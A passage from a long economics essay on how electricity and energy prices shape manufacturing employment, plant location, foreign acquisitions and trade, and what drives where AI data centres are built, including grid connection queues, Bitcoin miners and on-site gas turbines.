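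### Why the answers differ

The estimates are closer to one another than the headlines suggest. The table converts each to the effect of a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity. The Gerster and Lamp figure is the effect of the 2013 exemption, scaled down and reversed because the exemption cut the average newly exempt plant's electricity bill by about a quarter.

| Study | Who it covers | Effect on jobs of 10% dearer electricity |
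|---|---|---|
| Gerster and Lamp | German plants using 1–10 GWh | −0.3% (likely range −1.2% to +0.7%) |
| von Graevenitz and Rottner | German plants of many sizes | No fall in hours worked |
| CERE | Swedish manufacturers | Generally no significant effect |
| Bijnens and colleagues (sectors) | Most electricity-intensive sectors, 14 countries | −0.5% |
| Bijnens and colleagues (firms) | Most affected industries, six countries | −1% to −2% |

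Most of the remaining difference comes from which manufacturers are in the sample. According to Oxford Economics' *Don't blame carbon costs for European industry's woes, yet* (2026), energy of all kinds cost EU manufacturers 8.1 percent of their value added in 2025, but up to 21 percent in chemicals and 55 percent in iron and steel. Value added is what a firm has left for wages and profit after paying its suppliers of materials. A 10 percent rise in energy costs takes less than 1 percent of value added from the average manufacturer, but more than 5 percent from a steelmaker with the highest costs. The average effect across all factories will therefore be close to zero even if steelmakers are in serious trouble.

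The first and last rows still conflict somewhat, because the plants Gerster and Lamp studied were also electricity-intensive. One possible reason is that price cuts affect plants less than price rises do. A plant that must requalify for its discount each year has little reason to hire permanent staff, whereas a plant that can't pay its bills has to cut costs. Bijnens, Konings and Vanormelingen checked for this and found larger effects when prices rose than when they fell, though the difference was not statistically significant.

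If this is right, the German threshold studies are good evidence about whether a government should extend relief to medium-sized plants, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it took relief away from large ones. Gerster and Lamp similarly caution against applying their results to larger plants and larger price shocks.

Studies that follow individual plants also tend to miss closures. Von Graevenitz and Rottner measure how a plant changes from year to year, so a plant that shuts drops out of the sample. Sector-wide data include closures, but they also include the orders and workers that surviving competitors pick up.

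### Germany after 2022

The loss of Russian gas was a much larger shock than any in these studies. By the end of 2022, Germany's energy-intensive industries were producing nearly a fifth less than a year earlier, while total industrial output had fallen by only a few percent. Banque de France's *The 2022 gas price shock* (2026) finds that chemicals and metals were among the hardest-hit industries in Europe, and that Germany was among the hardest-hit countries.

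The gap later narrowed, mainly because the rest of German industry declined. In spring 2025 energy-intensive output was about 15 percent below its February 2022 level, and total industrial output was nearly 10 percent below. Makers of cars and machinery, whose electricity bills are small, were struggling with weak exports and Chinese competition. If energy-intensive output would otherwise have fallen as much as total industrial output, expensive energy explains only 5 or 6 percentage points of its 15 percent fall.

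Electricity accounts for only some of even those points. Ammonia makers use gas as a raw material, and many chemical and glass plants burn it for heat. Banque de France also notes that European industry has been moving since the early 2000s from energy-intensive products towards others such as pharmaceuticals and electronics, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

At first, manufacturing's value added held up better than its output, partly because firms could import the most energy-intensive materials. Suppose a German company uses €350 of gas to make €400 of ammonia, which it then turns into more valuable chemicals. If it buys the ammonia abroad for €400, German ammonia output falls by €400 but German value added falls by only €50. The later stages of production, which generate most of the wages and profits, continue as before.

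Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller of the Halle Institute for Economic Research had predicted this in 2022. They calculated that German industry could cut its gas use by about a quarter and lose less than 3 percent of its sales if it stopped making products that needed a lot of gas and were easy to import. French firms had responded to high energy prices in the same way before the crisis, and Chinese firms had done so in response to power shortages. Importing these products works as long as foreign suppliers are reliable, and governments may doubt that they are when the product is steel or fertiliser.

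Some plants closed permanently. The aluminium company Speira stopped smelting at Neuss in 2023 to focus on recycling and processing metal. BASF closed one of its two ammonia plants at Ludwigshafen, along with several units that made ingredients for plastics. In 2025 Dow announced that it would shut a chlorine plant at Schkopau, one of the most electricity-intensive types of chemical plant. But even smelters do not always close when electricity prices are high. Trimet, Germany's largest aluminium producer, cut its output during the crisis and began to restore it in 2024.

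Chemical plant closures across Europe were still accelerating after energy prices had fallen from their peak. Chemical Processing's *European chemical plant closures outpace investment, Cefic report finds* reports that closures since 2022 account for 37 million tonnes of annual capacity, about 9 percent of the European total, and some 20,000 direct jobs. The count comes from Cefic, an industry association that lobbies for cheaper energy, and it doesn't separate energy costs from weak demand or a worldwide glut of chemicals. But closure announcements are easier to verify than most lobbying figures.

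The European chemical industry employs about 1.2 million people. When it lost 9 percent of its capacity, it lost less than 2 percent of its jobs, because basic chemical plants are huge and need few workers. Studies that measure harm by employment can therefore miss most of a decline in production.

The delay between the price shock and the closures also makes sense because, as with old chips, an owner keeps a plant going while sales cover its running costs, even if they will never pay for a replacement. The owner decides whether to close it when a furnace needs rebuilding or a safety inspection requires expensive repairs, which may be years after prices rose. Studies that look one or two years ahead will catch few of these decisions. Cefic reports that the new capacity companies announced in Europe fell from 2.7 million tonnes in 2022 to 0.3 million a year, which suggests that many owners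 have already decided.

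## Do companies move investment and trade to countries with cheaper energy?

A company that decides not to rebuild a furnace in Germany may build one in Texas, buy a plant there, or import the metal. Studies of existing factories can't show which, because they track only the places that lose production. Other economists have therefore looked at where companies open new plants, which foreign firms they buy, and what countries trade.

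### Choosing a site within one country

American cities share a currency and a national market, so local cost differences should affect where companies build. *The Location and Employment Choices of New Firms* (Carlton, 1983) studied new plants making plastic products, communications equipment and electronic components. It found that companies in all three industries tended to avoid metropolitan areas with high electricity prices, according to *How Do Energy Prices, and Labor and Environmental Regulations Affect Local Manufacturing* (Kahn and Mansur, 2010).

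Makers of electronic equipment spend little on electricity, so it is odd that its price would matter to them. *Assessing the Impacts of Regional Characteristics on the Location of Manufacturing Facilities* (Calzonetti and Hemphill, 1990) gives some reasons for caution. Carlton's 1979 work on the same industries found no clear effect of energy costs on new independent makers of communications equipment. In 1985 Timothy Bartik found that energy prices had no significant effect on where large companies opened branch plants, though strong unions deterred them. Carlton also took his new plants from a commercial business directory. A researcher later checked 1,378 "new" New Jersey firms in that directory and found that only 35 percent were really new.

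Cities with cheap power may also have cheap land or weak unions, which could attract manufacturers too. Kahn and Mansur reduced this problem by comparing neighbouring counties within metropolitan areas, which share workers, customers and climate but sometimes have different electric utilities. The typical price gap was about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour where the utilities differed. Their data covered 21 manufacturing industries from 1998 to 2006.

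Metal producers, the heaviest users of electricity, clustered in counties where it was cheaper than in neighbouring ones. In the main estimates, a county where electricity cost 10 percent more than in its neighbour had 6 to 8 percent fewer jobs in primary metals. This figure covers only counties that had such jobs or that the calculation treated as close to having them. There was no effect in printing. Eleven industries that use little electricity had more jobs where it was more expensive, perhaps because busy urban counties attract them despite the price. Chemicals and paper responded less than their electricity use would suggest, and makers of transport equipment responded more.

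Kahn and Mansur also compared the effects of electricity prices and labour law on jobs. "Right-to-work" laws, in force in 22 states at the time, let employees refuse to support a union financially. Losing such a law had the same estimated effect on jobs at metal producers as a 3.8 percent rise in the electricity price, and the same effect on jobs at makers of wood products as a 118 percent rise. The published version, *Do local energy prices and regulation affect the geographic concentration of employment?* (Kahn and Mansur, 2013), again found that energy-intensive industries concentrate where electricity is cheap.

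These effects are large given electricity's small share of costs. If electricity makes up 6 percent of a metal producer's costs, a 10 percent rise in its price adds 0.6 percent to total costs but is associated with up to 8 percent fewer jobs. That is more than 10 percent of jobs for each 1 percent increase in costs, compared with 2 to 4 percent in the European estimates for existing factories. One likely reason is that a company loses almost no access to workers or customers by choosing the next county, but loses much more by choosing another country. When the comparison used only price changes between 1998 and 2006, the effect on metals was about half as large, which suggests that much of the clustering took decades.

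Clusters of energy-intensive industry can outlast the energy advantage that created them. Greenspon and colleagues found that American counties with better access to natural gas quickly gained energy-intensive jobs. The gains lasted until the 1970s in gas-intensive industries and until 1997 in electricity-intensive ones, although the 1970s energy crisis weakened them considerably.

### Buying firms abroad

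Across borders, distance, language and the size of the market can easily hide the effect of energy prices. Economists deal with this using a gravity model, named after Newton's law, in which the flow between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. Saussay and Sato (2024), in *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location*, added energy prices to such a model and applied it to takeovers of manufacturers in 41 countries. In simplified form,

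deals by firms in A for firms in B = (size of A × size of B ÷ barriers between them) × (energy price in B ÷ energy price in A)^β

A negative β means that companies buy more firms where energy is cheaper than at home. The estimate was about −0.32, so a 10 percent increase in the ratio of home to foreign energy prices went with about 3.2 percent more cross-border acquisitions. For example, if energy costs the same in countries A and B and then becomes 10 percent more expensive in A, firms in A should buy about 3 percent more firms in B.

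The model compares industries within each country. If gas becomes cheaper in the United States, American chemical makers save more than American machinery makers, and the model tests whether foreign buyers shift towards American chemicals. This keeps a general American boom from being mistaken for an effect of cheap gas, but the model also can't detect an advantage that all American industries share. The energy price combines electricity, gas, oil and coal in the proportions that each industry uses, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of electricity.

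Energy prices had no effect in most deals, according to the 2023 manuscript of the study (Saussay and Sato, 2023). The average effect came from two groups, which together made up 34 percent of the 22,241 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2014. In deals between rich and emerging economies, where most buyers were in the rich ones, a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices went with about 5 percent more acquisitions. In deals between two rich countries within the same energy-intensive industry, it went with about 3 percent more.

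The result for emerging economies may partly reflect other policies. A government that keeps fuel cheap for its steelmakers often gives them cheap land and loans as well, so the model's estimate of energy's effect could include the effects of the land and loans.

Acquisitions are also an imperfect measure of where production goes. They leave out newly built plants, which investors can put wherever costs are lowest. In an earlier version of their paper, *The impacts of energy prices on industrial foreign investment location* (2018), Saussay and Sato note that acquisitions made up about half of cross-border investment by value in the main economies. Buying a foreign factory changes its owner but may not change what it produces. The buyer may also have to pay more for a factory with cheap power, and so gain little from the low price. For these reasons, investment in new plants may well respond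 more strongly to energy prices than acquisitions do. Saussay and Sato found slightly larger effects when buyers bought single plants or divisions instead of whole companies, but the difference could be due to chance.

Counting deals also gives a deal for a small workshop the same weight as one for a large chemical company. Saussay and Sato did not use deal values in their main analysis because they had reliable values for too few deals.

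In a simulation of a carbon tax of $50 a tonne in the EU alone, with no exemptions for industry, takeovers of EU manufacturers fell by 4.8 percent on average. They fell by 0.8 percent in Sweden, where little electricity comes from fossil fuels, and by 16.1 percent in Bulgaria. Takeovers outside the EU rose by 0.6 percent. The simulation leaves out knock-on effects on the wider economy, so the true losses could be larger.

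### Moving factories and shifting trade

Some companies close a plant in one country and move its work to another. Eurofound, an EU agency, collects news reports of large job losses and gains. Its records for 2002 to 2013 contain 634 usable cases of manufacturers moving production out of an EU country. The EU had nearly 16,000 manufacturers with at least 250 employees, so perhaps one in 300 made such a move in a typical year.

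A discrete-choice model can show what drew these firms to one country over another. It gives each possible destination a score that depends on its electricity price, taxes, market size, distance and so on. The probability that a firm chooses country *j* is then

P(j) = e^(score of j) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all countries

Among firms that had already decided to move, a 1 percent higher electricity price reduced a country's chance of being chosen by about 0.7 percent, according to a model fitted to the firms' choices. Prices at home hardly affected whether firms left. A 1 percent increase raised the chance of leaving by only about 0.005 percent.

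Much of this contrast follows from the formula. A 1 percent price rise changes the probability that a firm chooses a country by an amount proportional to 1 − P(j). This factor is close to 1 for any one foreign destination, but close to zero for the home country, because nearly all firms stay. Still, the figures fit the evidence that owners of existing factories rarely leave over a modest price rise. They also suggest that a country with expensive power may lose investment it would otherwise have attracted, without any announcement of the loss.

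Distance mattered far more than electricity. China received 15 percent of the moves, and the model predicts it would have received almost 85 percent if it had been in eastern Europe. The electricity result is somewhat fragile. It lost statistical significance when the model used each destination's price relative to the price at home, which is the comparison a firm would presumably make. The model also left out gas prices, so the effect it attributed to electricity may have come from the prices of other fuels.

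Trade responds even less than investment. Misato Sato and Antoine Dechezleprêtre studied trade between 42 countries in 62 industries from 1996 to 2011 in *Asymmetric industrial energy prices and international trade* (2015). When the energy price gap between two countries widened by 10 percent, the country with more expensive energy increased its imports from the other by an average of 0.2 percent. The effect was larger in energy-intensive industries, but even there changes in the gap explained less than 0.01 percent of the variation in trade.

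Acquisitions responded about sixteen times as strongly as trade. The two results are consistent because a year's acquisitions are new decisions, while most of a year's trade comes from factories that companies built long ago. If cheap energy attracts slightly more investment every year, trade will change only as old plants close and new ones open.

### The shale gas boom

Between 2007 and 2012, the real price of natural gas in the United States fell by about half, after drilling companies learned to extract gas from shale. Gas is expensive to ship overseas, so prices in Europe and Asia did not fall with it. The US price drop is a good natural experiment because it was caused by geology and technology, not by anything manufacturers did.

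Rabah Arezki, Thiemo Fetzer and Frank Pisch (2017), in *On the comparative advantage of U.S. manufacturing*, compared industries that use a lot of energy with those that use little as the gap between American and European energy prices grew. They estimated that cheaper energy from the shale gas boom raised American manufacturing exports by about 10 percent. Some of the growth came from American firms exporting new products or entering new markets.

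Energy-intensive British companies also became more likely to invest in the United States after the boom, according to Saussay and Sato's account of *Energy Endowments and the Location of Manufacturing Firms* (Manderson and Kneller, 2020).

The effect on jobs was much smaller. In *The Impacts of Lower Natural Gas Prices on Jobs in the U.S.*, Gray and his co-authors used confidential plant records from 1972 to 2012 to estimate how gas and electricity prices affect employment in each county over five years. By their estimate, the halving of the gas price raised manufacturing employment by 0.6 percent, and by 1.8 percent in the quarter of industries that use the most gas. While the gas price was halving, total manufacturing employment fell by 17.8 percent, mostly because of the recession, so cheap gas offset very little of the loss. But it explained more than half of the difference in job growth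 between gas-intensive industries and the rest.

Earlier estimates, from national data, put the gain as high as 9.1 percent for the most energy-intensive tenth of industries and 30 percent for fertiliser. Gray and his co-authors got smaller numbers partly because they accounted for local conditions, such as nearby suppliers and skilled workers. Places with cheap gas often also had these advantages, and national data can't separate their effects from the effect of cheap gas.

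A 10 percent rise in exports can be consistent with a 0.6 percent rise in jobs. American manufacturers export roughly a fifth of what they make, so 10 percent more exports adds at most about 2 percent to output. The growth was also concentrated in industries such as chemicals, where a large plant needs few workers. The American experience suggests that cheap energy may raise a country's exports without creating many factory jobs.

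The boom is weaker evidence about electricity, because American industrial electricity prices changed much less than gas prices over these years. A fertiliser plant in Louisiana is evidence that cheap gas attracts industries that need gas.

### What if energy costs twice as much?

Large electricity users in Europe pay about twice the American price. The table applies these estimates to a gap of that size, assuming that each elasticity stays the same however large the gap is.

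| Outcome for the country or county with dearer energy | 10% dearer | Twice as dear |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in primary metals, compared with the next US county | −8% | −45% |
| Its chance of attracting a factory that is moving | −6% | −38% |
| Its firms' acquisitions in the cheaper country | +3% | +25% |
| Its imports from the cheaper country | +0.2% | +1.5% |

The second column is much less reliable than the first because its figures depend heavily on the formula used. For the factory-moving estimate, a constant elasticity of 0.7 implies that doubling the price reduces a country's chance of getting the factory by 38 percent. The discrete-choice model that produced the estimate implies a fall of about 50 percent, and a straight line implies 70 percent. The three formulas give nearly the same result for a 10 percent change, and most price changes in the data are small, so the data can't show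 which formula is right for a doubling.

Factories may also close when electricity prices pass a certain threshold, which none of these formulas includes. An aluminium smelter that can afford at most 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour may keep running when its price rises from 5 to 6 cents, but it will close if the price rises from 8 to 9 cents and stays there. For the most electricity-intensive products, a doubling of the price could therefore do far more damage than the estimates in the table.

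The table may overstate the damage to the rest of the economy. If a country's steel and chemical exports fall, its currency tends to weaken, which makes its machinery and medicines cheaper abroad. Ricardo's argument implies that the country ends up exporting a different mix of goods, and its people are poorer by the extra cost of their energy and imports. Estimates that compare one industry with another can't measure this adjustment. Exemptions from taxes and grid charges also protect many of the firms most likely to leave.

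### Importing only the power-hungry part

A country with expensive electricity can keep part of an industry by importing the materials that take the most energy to make. In 2022, German chemical companies imported ammonia and kept making the products that use it. This approach may become more important if heavy industry gives up fossil fuels. Ships carry coal and oil cheaply, so a steelmaker in Japan can use Australian coal. Electricity and hydrogen are much harder to transport, so factories that depend on them have a stronger reason to locate near plentiful sun, wind or hydropower. Sascha Samadi, Andreas Fischer and Stefan Lechtenböhmer (2023) called this *The renewables pull effect*.

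*Impact of global heterogeneity of renewable energy supply on heavy industrial production and green value chains*, by Philipp Verpoort and colleagues (2024), estimates how much companies could save by moving production to countries with cheaper electricity. If electricity were €40 per megawatt-hour cheaper abroad, which is close to the 2025 gap in wholesale prices between the EU and the United States, relocating would save 18 percent for steel, 32 percent for urea (a fertiliser) and 38 percent for ethylene (an ingredient of plastics). Importing hydrogen to keep the whole industry at home would cost substantially more than relocating, but importing a half-finished product would save almost as much as full relocation.

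In steelmaking, for example, making iron with hydrogen takes roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, mostly to produce the hydrogen, and melting the iron into steel takes about 500 more. If electricity costs €40 more per megawatt-hour in one country than in another, making the iron there costs €120 more per tonne and melting it costs €20 more. A steelmaker in the expensive country that imports iron from the cheaper one therefore avoids €120 of the €140 disadvantage, minus some extra cost for shipping and reheating. It keeps the melting, casting and rolling, which provide most of the jobs.

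The savings depend on the cost of capital and sunshine, because building the plant accounts for nearly all the cost of solar power. Suppose panels cost $700 per kilowatt and last 25 years. Each kilowatt might produce 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year at a site in a sunny country and 960 at a site in northern Europe. If both owners finance their panels at 5 percent, the power costs 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in the sunny country and 5.2 cents in northern Europe. If investors demand 12 percent in the sunny country because they consider it risky, power there costs 4.1 cents, and more than half the advantage disappears.

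So far the renewables pull is mainly a prediction from cost models, since companies have built few large plants of this kind. Some recent decisions fit that prediction. In June 2025 the steel company ArcelorMittal gave up €1.3 billion in German subsidies for plants in Bremen and Eisenhüttenstadt that would have made iron with gas and later hydrogen. It went ahead with an electric furnace at Dunkirk in France, where nuclear power keeps electricity cheaper. But ArcelorMittal also blamed weak demand and cheap steel imports for its decision to drop the German plants.

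## How far does electricity decide where AI data centres are built?

Companies that build AI data centres usually care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. They should be able to move to cheap power far more easily than steelmakers can, because a data centre's product travels by fibre-optic cable. Bitcoin miners, who also run buildings full of chips and want electricity just as badly, do move to places where it is cheap.

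### Bitcoin miners move to cheap power

Bitcoin miners compete by having computers make huge numbers of random guesses, and the network pays new coins to the miner whose guess is right. A guess is worth the same wherever a miner makes it. Miners need little bandwidth and no nearby customers, and they can switch off for an hour without losing any work.

Electricity makes up most of Bitcoin miners' costs. The Antminer S19 Pro, a popular mining machine, sold for about $2,400 in 2020 and draws 3.25 kilowatts. If it lasts three years, the machine costs 9 cents an hour, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds another 16 cents. Doubling the power price would raise the total by 64 percent, compared with 4 percent for an H100 AI chip.

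Before 2021, many Chinese Bitcoin miners trucked their machines to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal regions for the winter. China's government shut mining down in May and June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of global mining fell from 44 percent in May to almost nothing in July, while the American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. Global mining power fell by about half and recovered by the end of the year. The centre later put China's share back at about a fifth, so some Chinese miners had only gone into hiding, but much of the industry had moved abroad within months.

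Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power, briefly became the second-largest Bitcoin-mining country. Its grid couldn't meet the miners' demand, and in early 2022 the country cut off their electricity.

Some bitcoin miners now rent their sites to AI companies. Cipher leases its Black Pearl site to Amazon, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues' *US Grid Constraints* (2026). An efficient mining machine earned around 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used in 2025, while an H100 AI chip earned about $2.70 at late November 2026 rental prices. A tenant with AI chips can therefore pay far more for a grid connection, and has much less reason to leave over a few cents' difference in the price of a kilowatt-hour.

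### What AI developers look for

Developers weigh the price of power and how long they must wait to get it, as well as fibre links, network delay for users, taxes, land, law, local consent and access to chips.

A signal covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a user 1,000 kilometres from a data centre waits at least 10 milliseconds for a reply. That is far too slow for some financial trading, and *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) gives this as the reason data centres cluster around New York. No user is waiting for a reply while a model trains, so training can happen almost anywhere. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) argues that inference (running a trained model for its users) works better close to customers. Delay matters more for voice assistants, and for robots that rely on a distant data centre, than for chatbots. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer,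 so few people would notice another 10 milliseconds.

Taxes can matter as much as the power price. In Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt data centre, servers account for about $5.1 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost. A 6 percent sales tax on servers would add around $300 million a year, as much as raising the power price by 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia and many other American states exempt large data centres from this tax.

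Land is a minor cost, but a developer needs permission to use it. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. A survey that summer found that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Many people worry that they will pay for the new power lines, and money alone may not persuade them to accept a data centre.

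The law can also rule out a whole country. Since 2022, American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and cheap Chinese power can't make up for that. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It adds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, despite complaints about American grids.

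### Where the sites are

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) maps the AI data centres of six large American technology companies. It projects that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific will have more than 90 percent of the companies' computing capacity. Fewer than ten American states and foreign countries account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity the sites are projected to need in 2030.

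Chen and colleagues used a language model to infer why each company builds its data centres where it does, based on company reports, policy documents and news coverage. Amazon seems to follow its customers, Microsoft and Oracle seem to prefer places with favourable taxes and rules, and Google and Meta seem to look for renewable power and good network links. Companies like to advertise their renewable power but rarely mention their tax breaks, so the results probably overstate the role of clean energy.

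According to Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. This is good evidence that AI companies are not building beside remote waterfalls, as Norway's fertiliser makers did, but only weak evidence that they want to be near their users, because a city of 100,000 needn't be a large market. Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building the first Stargate campus, has about 130,000 people and is some 240 kilometres from Fort Worth. Cities of this size also have construction workers, fibre and large substations, which could attract developers.

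Northern Virginia is the clearest case of a place where data centres keep expanding even though new power is slow to arrive. It has about 13 percent of the world's operating data centre capacity, and new sites there wait five to seven years for electricity, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Internet companies gathered in the area in the 1990s because early networks met there. CSIS expects it to remain the country's most important cluster because its fibre and closeness to users are hard to find elsewhere. Companies come partly because others came before them, as in the American counties with early dams.

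Developers with less need of those links are going elsewhere. CSIS, using forecasts from SemiAnalysis, expects data centre capacity to more than double in 29 states. Louisiana and Mississippi had hardly any capacity before they attracted sites of more than a gigawatt, while California and the Northeast are getting little. Cheap power could explain this pattern, since electricity is cheap in Louisiana and expensive in California, but so could speed, since Louisiana lets companies build power plants quickly and California does not. With so few large sites, nobody can separate the effects of price and speed by looking at location alone.

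If developers cared only about power, they might spread out much further. Qu and colleagues modelled the best places for new data centres worldwide, based on power, water, land, fibre and the cost of finance. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula came out best. Under existing plans, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centres would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving computing to better places could bring more than 95 percent of this delayed capacity online and would cut energy costs by 17 to 20 percent. This calculation shows what companies could do, but it leaves out some of their reasons for staying put. For example, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones, a serious drawback for sites near the Persian Gulf.

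### Why the wait is so long

When a developer asks for a large connection, the grid operator simulates the grid at its busiest to see which lines and transformers the new connection would overload. It then tells the developer what the upgrades would cost. The developer can accept or drop out, and if it drops out, the operator may have to repeat its studies for every project behind it in the queue.

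Power plants go through a similar process, which has slowed. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median new plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The queue for large users has grown as well. In October 2025, data centres seeking connections in Texas had a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts, while the state's total demand has never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts.

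Most of the data centres waiting for a grid connection will never open. Joining a queue costs little, so developers often apply for the same project in several places and keep the best offer. Because operators take requests largely in turn, valuable projects get stuck behind ones that may never be built. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places at the front. A company with idle chips could then pay to connect sooner, and access would depend less on how long each company had waited.

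Even within one state, power can be cheap in places that have little to spare for a new data centre. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) starts from the 20 cheapest points on a simulated Texas grid and tests whether each could take a 1-gigawatt data centre. The cheap points tended to be close together and to depend on the same transmission lines, so a low price was a poor sign of spare capacity. Power is often cheap where the lines are too small to carry it away, as it was near early dams, and those lines can also be too small to bring in enough for a large new user when the wind drops.

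*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 5 gigawatts of new data centres at six sites in Texas. If nobody built new infrastructure, the power shortage would be roughly 750 times larger at Childress, in the windy north-west, than at the site with the smallest shortage. Abilene would also have a large shortage. In the model, either new transmission lines or gas plants at the data centres solved the problem at every site. Stargate's developers have put gas turbines on the Abilene site.

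### What an earlier start is worth

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100 chips all year and each earns $2 an hour, for a total of $1.75 billion. With cooling, each chip uses 1.1 kilowatts, so together they use about 964 million kilowatt-hours a year. Paying 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour would cost the company $48 million a year, or ten days of revenue. On these figures, opening a year sooner looks well worth the higher power price.

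The comparison exaggerates the cost of waiting because it uses revenue rather than profit. The company must also pay for staff, repairs, the building and above all the chips. If it can put off these expenses until the power arrives, it saves about $1.30 per chip-hour, and a year's delay costs it about $565 million. If it can instead install the chips in somebody else's data centre for an extra 20 cents per chip-hour, the delay costs only $175 million.

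A delay also happens only once, while the company pays the higher power price every year. Over twenty years, at a discount rate of 7 percent, the 5-cent gap adds up to about $510 million in today's money. That is nearly as much as a one-year delay costs a company that can postpone its purchases. So price matters a good deal to an investor who can wait and expects to use a site for decades. AI companies are in a hurry, partly because they fear losing customers to a rival that trains a better model first.

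Newkirk and colleagues put speed and price into one measure. They modelled a data centre that trains AI models on 100,000 H100s at each of 4,317 places across the continental United States, and compared four ways to power it:

1. solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current, the kind the grid carries;
2. solar panels and batteries that supply direct current throughout;
3. gas turbines on site, with diesel generators as backup;
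4. a grid connection, at the ordinary industrial price.

The first three options have no link to the grid, and each must meet the data centre's full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. The second option leaves out the equipment that converts direct current to alternating current and back, which is possible because panels, batteries and chips all use direct current. This saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, or 18 percent.

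The grid was usually the cheapest option when each was compared by its lifetime cost per kilowatt-hour, including construction. Solar power is expensive when it has to run a data centre around the clock, because the owner must buy enough panels and batteries for the longest cloudy spell. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunshine over a year, but round-the-clock solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the Californian one.

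They then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

All four quantities are totals over the life of the project, discounted at 7 percent a year. They valued the lost computing by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of delay and by $2.40, the hourly rent of an H100 in the price index they used. They assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

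At $2.40 an hour, a year without power costs $2.1 billion. Solar power with direct current costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, while the study's figure for grid power in Houston is 5.5 cents. Solar would therefore cost the data centre about $207 million more a year. Over 25 years of operation, it would be worth the extra cost if it started a little over a year before the grid connection.

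When Newkirk and colleagues counted lost computing as a cost, solar with direct current was the cheapest option in 85 percent of places and the grid in the other 15 percent. The grid did best where power was cheap and the wait short, as in East Texas and Georgia, with prices below 6 cents and a three-year wait. When they assumed that a gas plant could be ready in three years, solar was cheapest in 55 percent of places, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

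The result depends heavily on the assumed value of a chip-hour, which the study varied from $1 to $4. At the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61. This break-even value is less than $1 in the sunniest places and over $4 in some cloudy ones.

A company loses the full $2.40 in rent if it already has the chips and they are sitting in a warehouse. If it can wait to buy them, it avoids spending $1.30, so it loses only $1.10. That is well below $1.61, so the grid would be cheaper than solar in more than half of the places. At the November 2026 rent of $2.95, the loss would be $1.65, and each would be cheaper in about half of the places. The 85 percent figure therefore best describes a company that has already committed itself to buying chips.

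The share also counts places on the map, most of which will never get a data centre. Newkirk and colleagues make several assumptions that favour solar, including that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay and that direct-current equipment, some of it not yet on sale, works at this scale. But their grid price leaves out new substations and lines, which favours the grid. Their waiting times come from the queues for power plants, which may differ from those for data centres. Most of these caveats don't change the central point that a company that already has its chips can rationally pay several times the grid price to start two years sooner.

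### Gas turbines on site

Most companies that don't want to wait are choosing gas. The best-known example is xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Works in Progress, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines beside it. CSIS notes that rented turbines of this kind cost much more per unit of power than a large plant on the grid.

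Developers had proposed or started 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power for American data centres by mid-2026. Satellite images show work has begun on about a fifth of the projects, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect much more. They think on-site power will supply well over half of new American capacity from 2028 and could exceed 40 gigawatts by that year. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, but its forecasters also track individual buildings. Both forecasts depend on projects that companies could still cancel.

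An on-site plant needs spare generators because it can't draw on other power plants when one of its own generators breaks down. The IEA estimates that developers must install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. At Patel's $1,500 per kilowatt, the whole plant costs $2,100 to $2,800 for each H100. Renting out the chip brings in that much in 30 to 40 days at late November rates, so, excluding fuel, the plant pays for itself if it lets the data centre open six weeks earlier.

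AI companies have made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centres running 99.999 percent of the time, but Meta aims for 99 percent at many of its new ones and installs no backup generators there, which saves about $1 million per megawatt. This trade makes sense for a company training a model, which can save its progress and resume after a failure, but not for a bank.

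The IEA doubts that building a gas plant on site is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. Makers of large gas turbines quote waits of three to four years, about twice the historical norm. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that developers are buying smaller engines and fuel cells, which arrive sooner. They add that a company that owns its plant controls the schedule, whereas a utility that promises 500 megawatts for 2027 may later delay it to 2029 without paying a penalty. Many of these plants are stopgaps until the grid connection arrives. The IEA finds that most data centre developers still prefer the grid.

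### Is power the main bottleneck?

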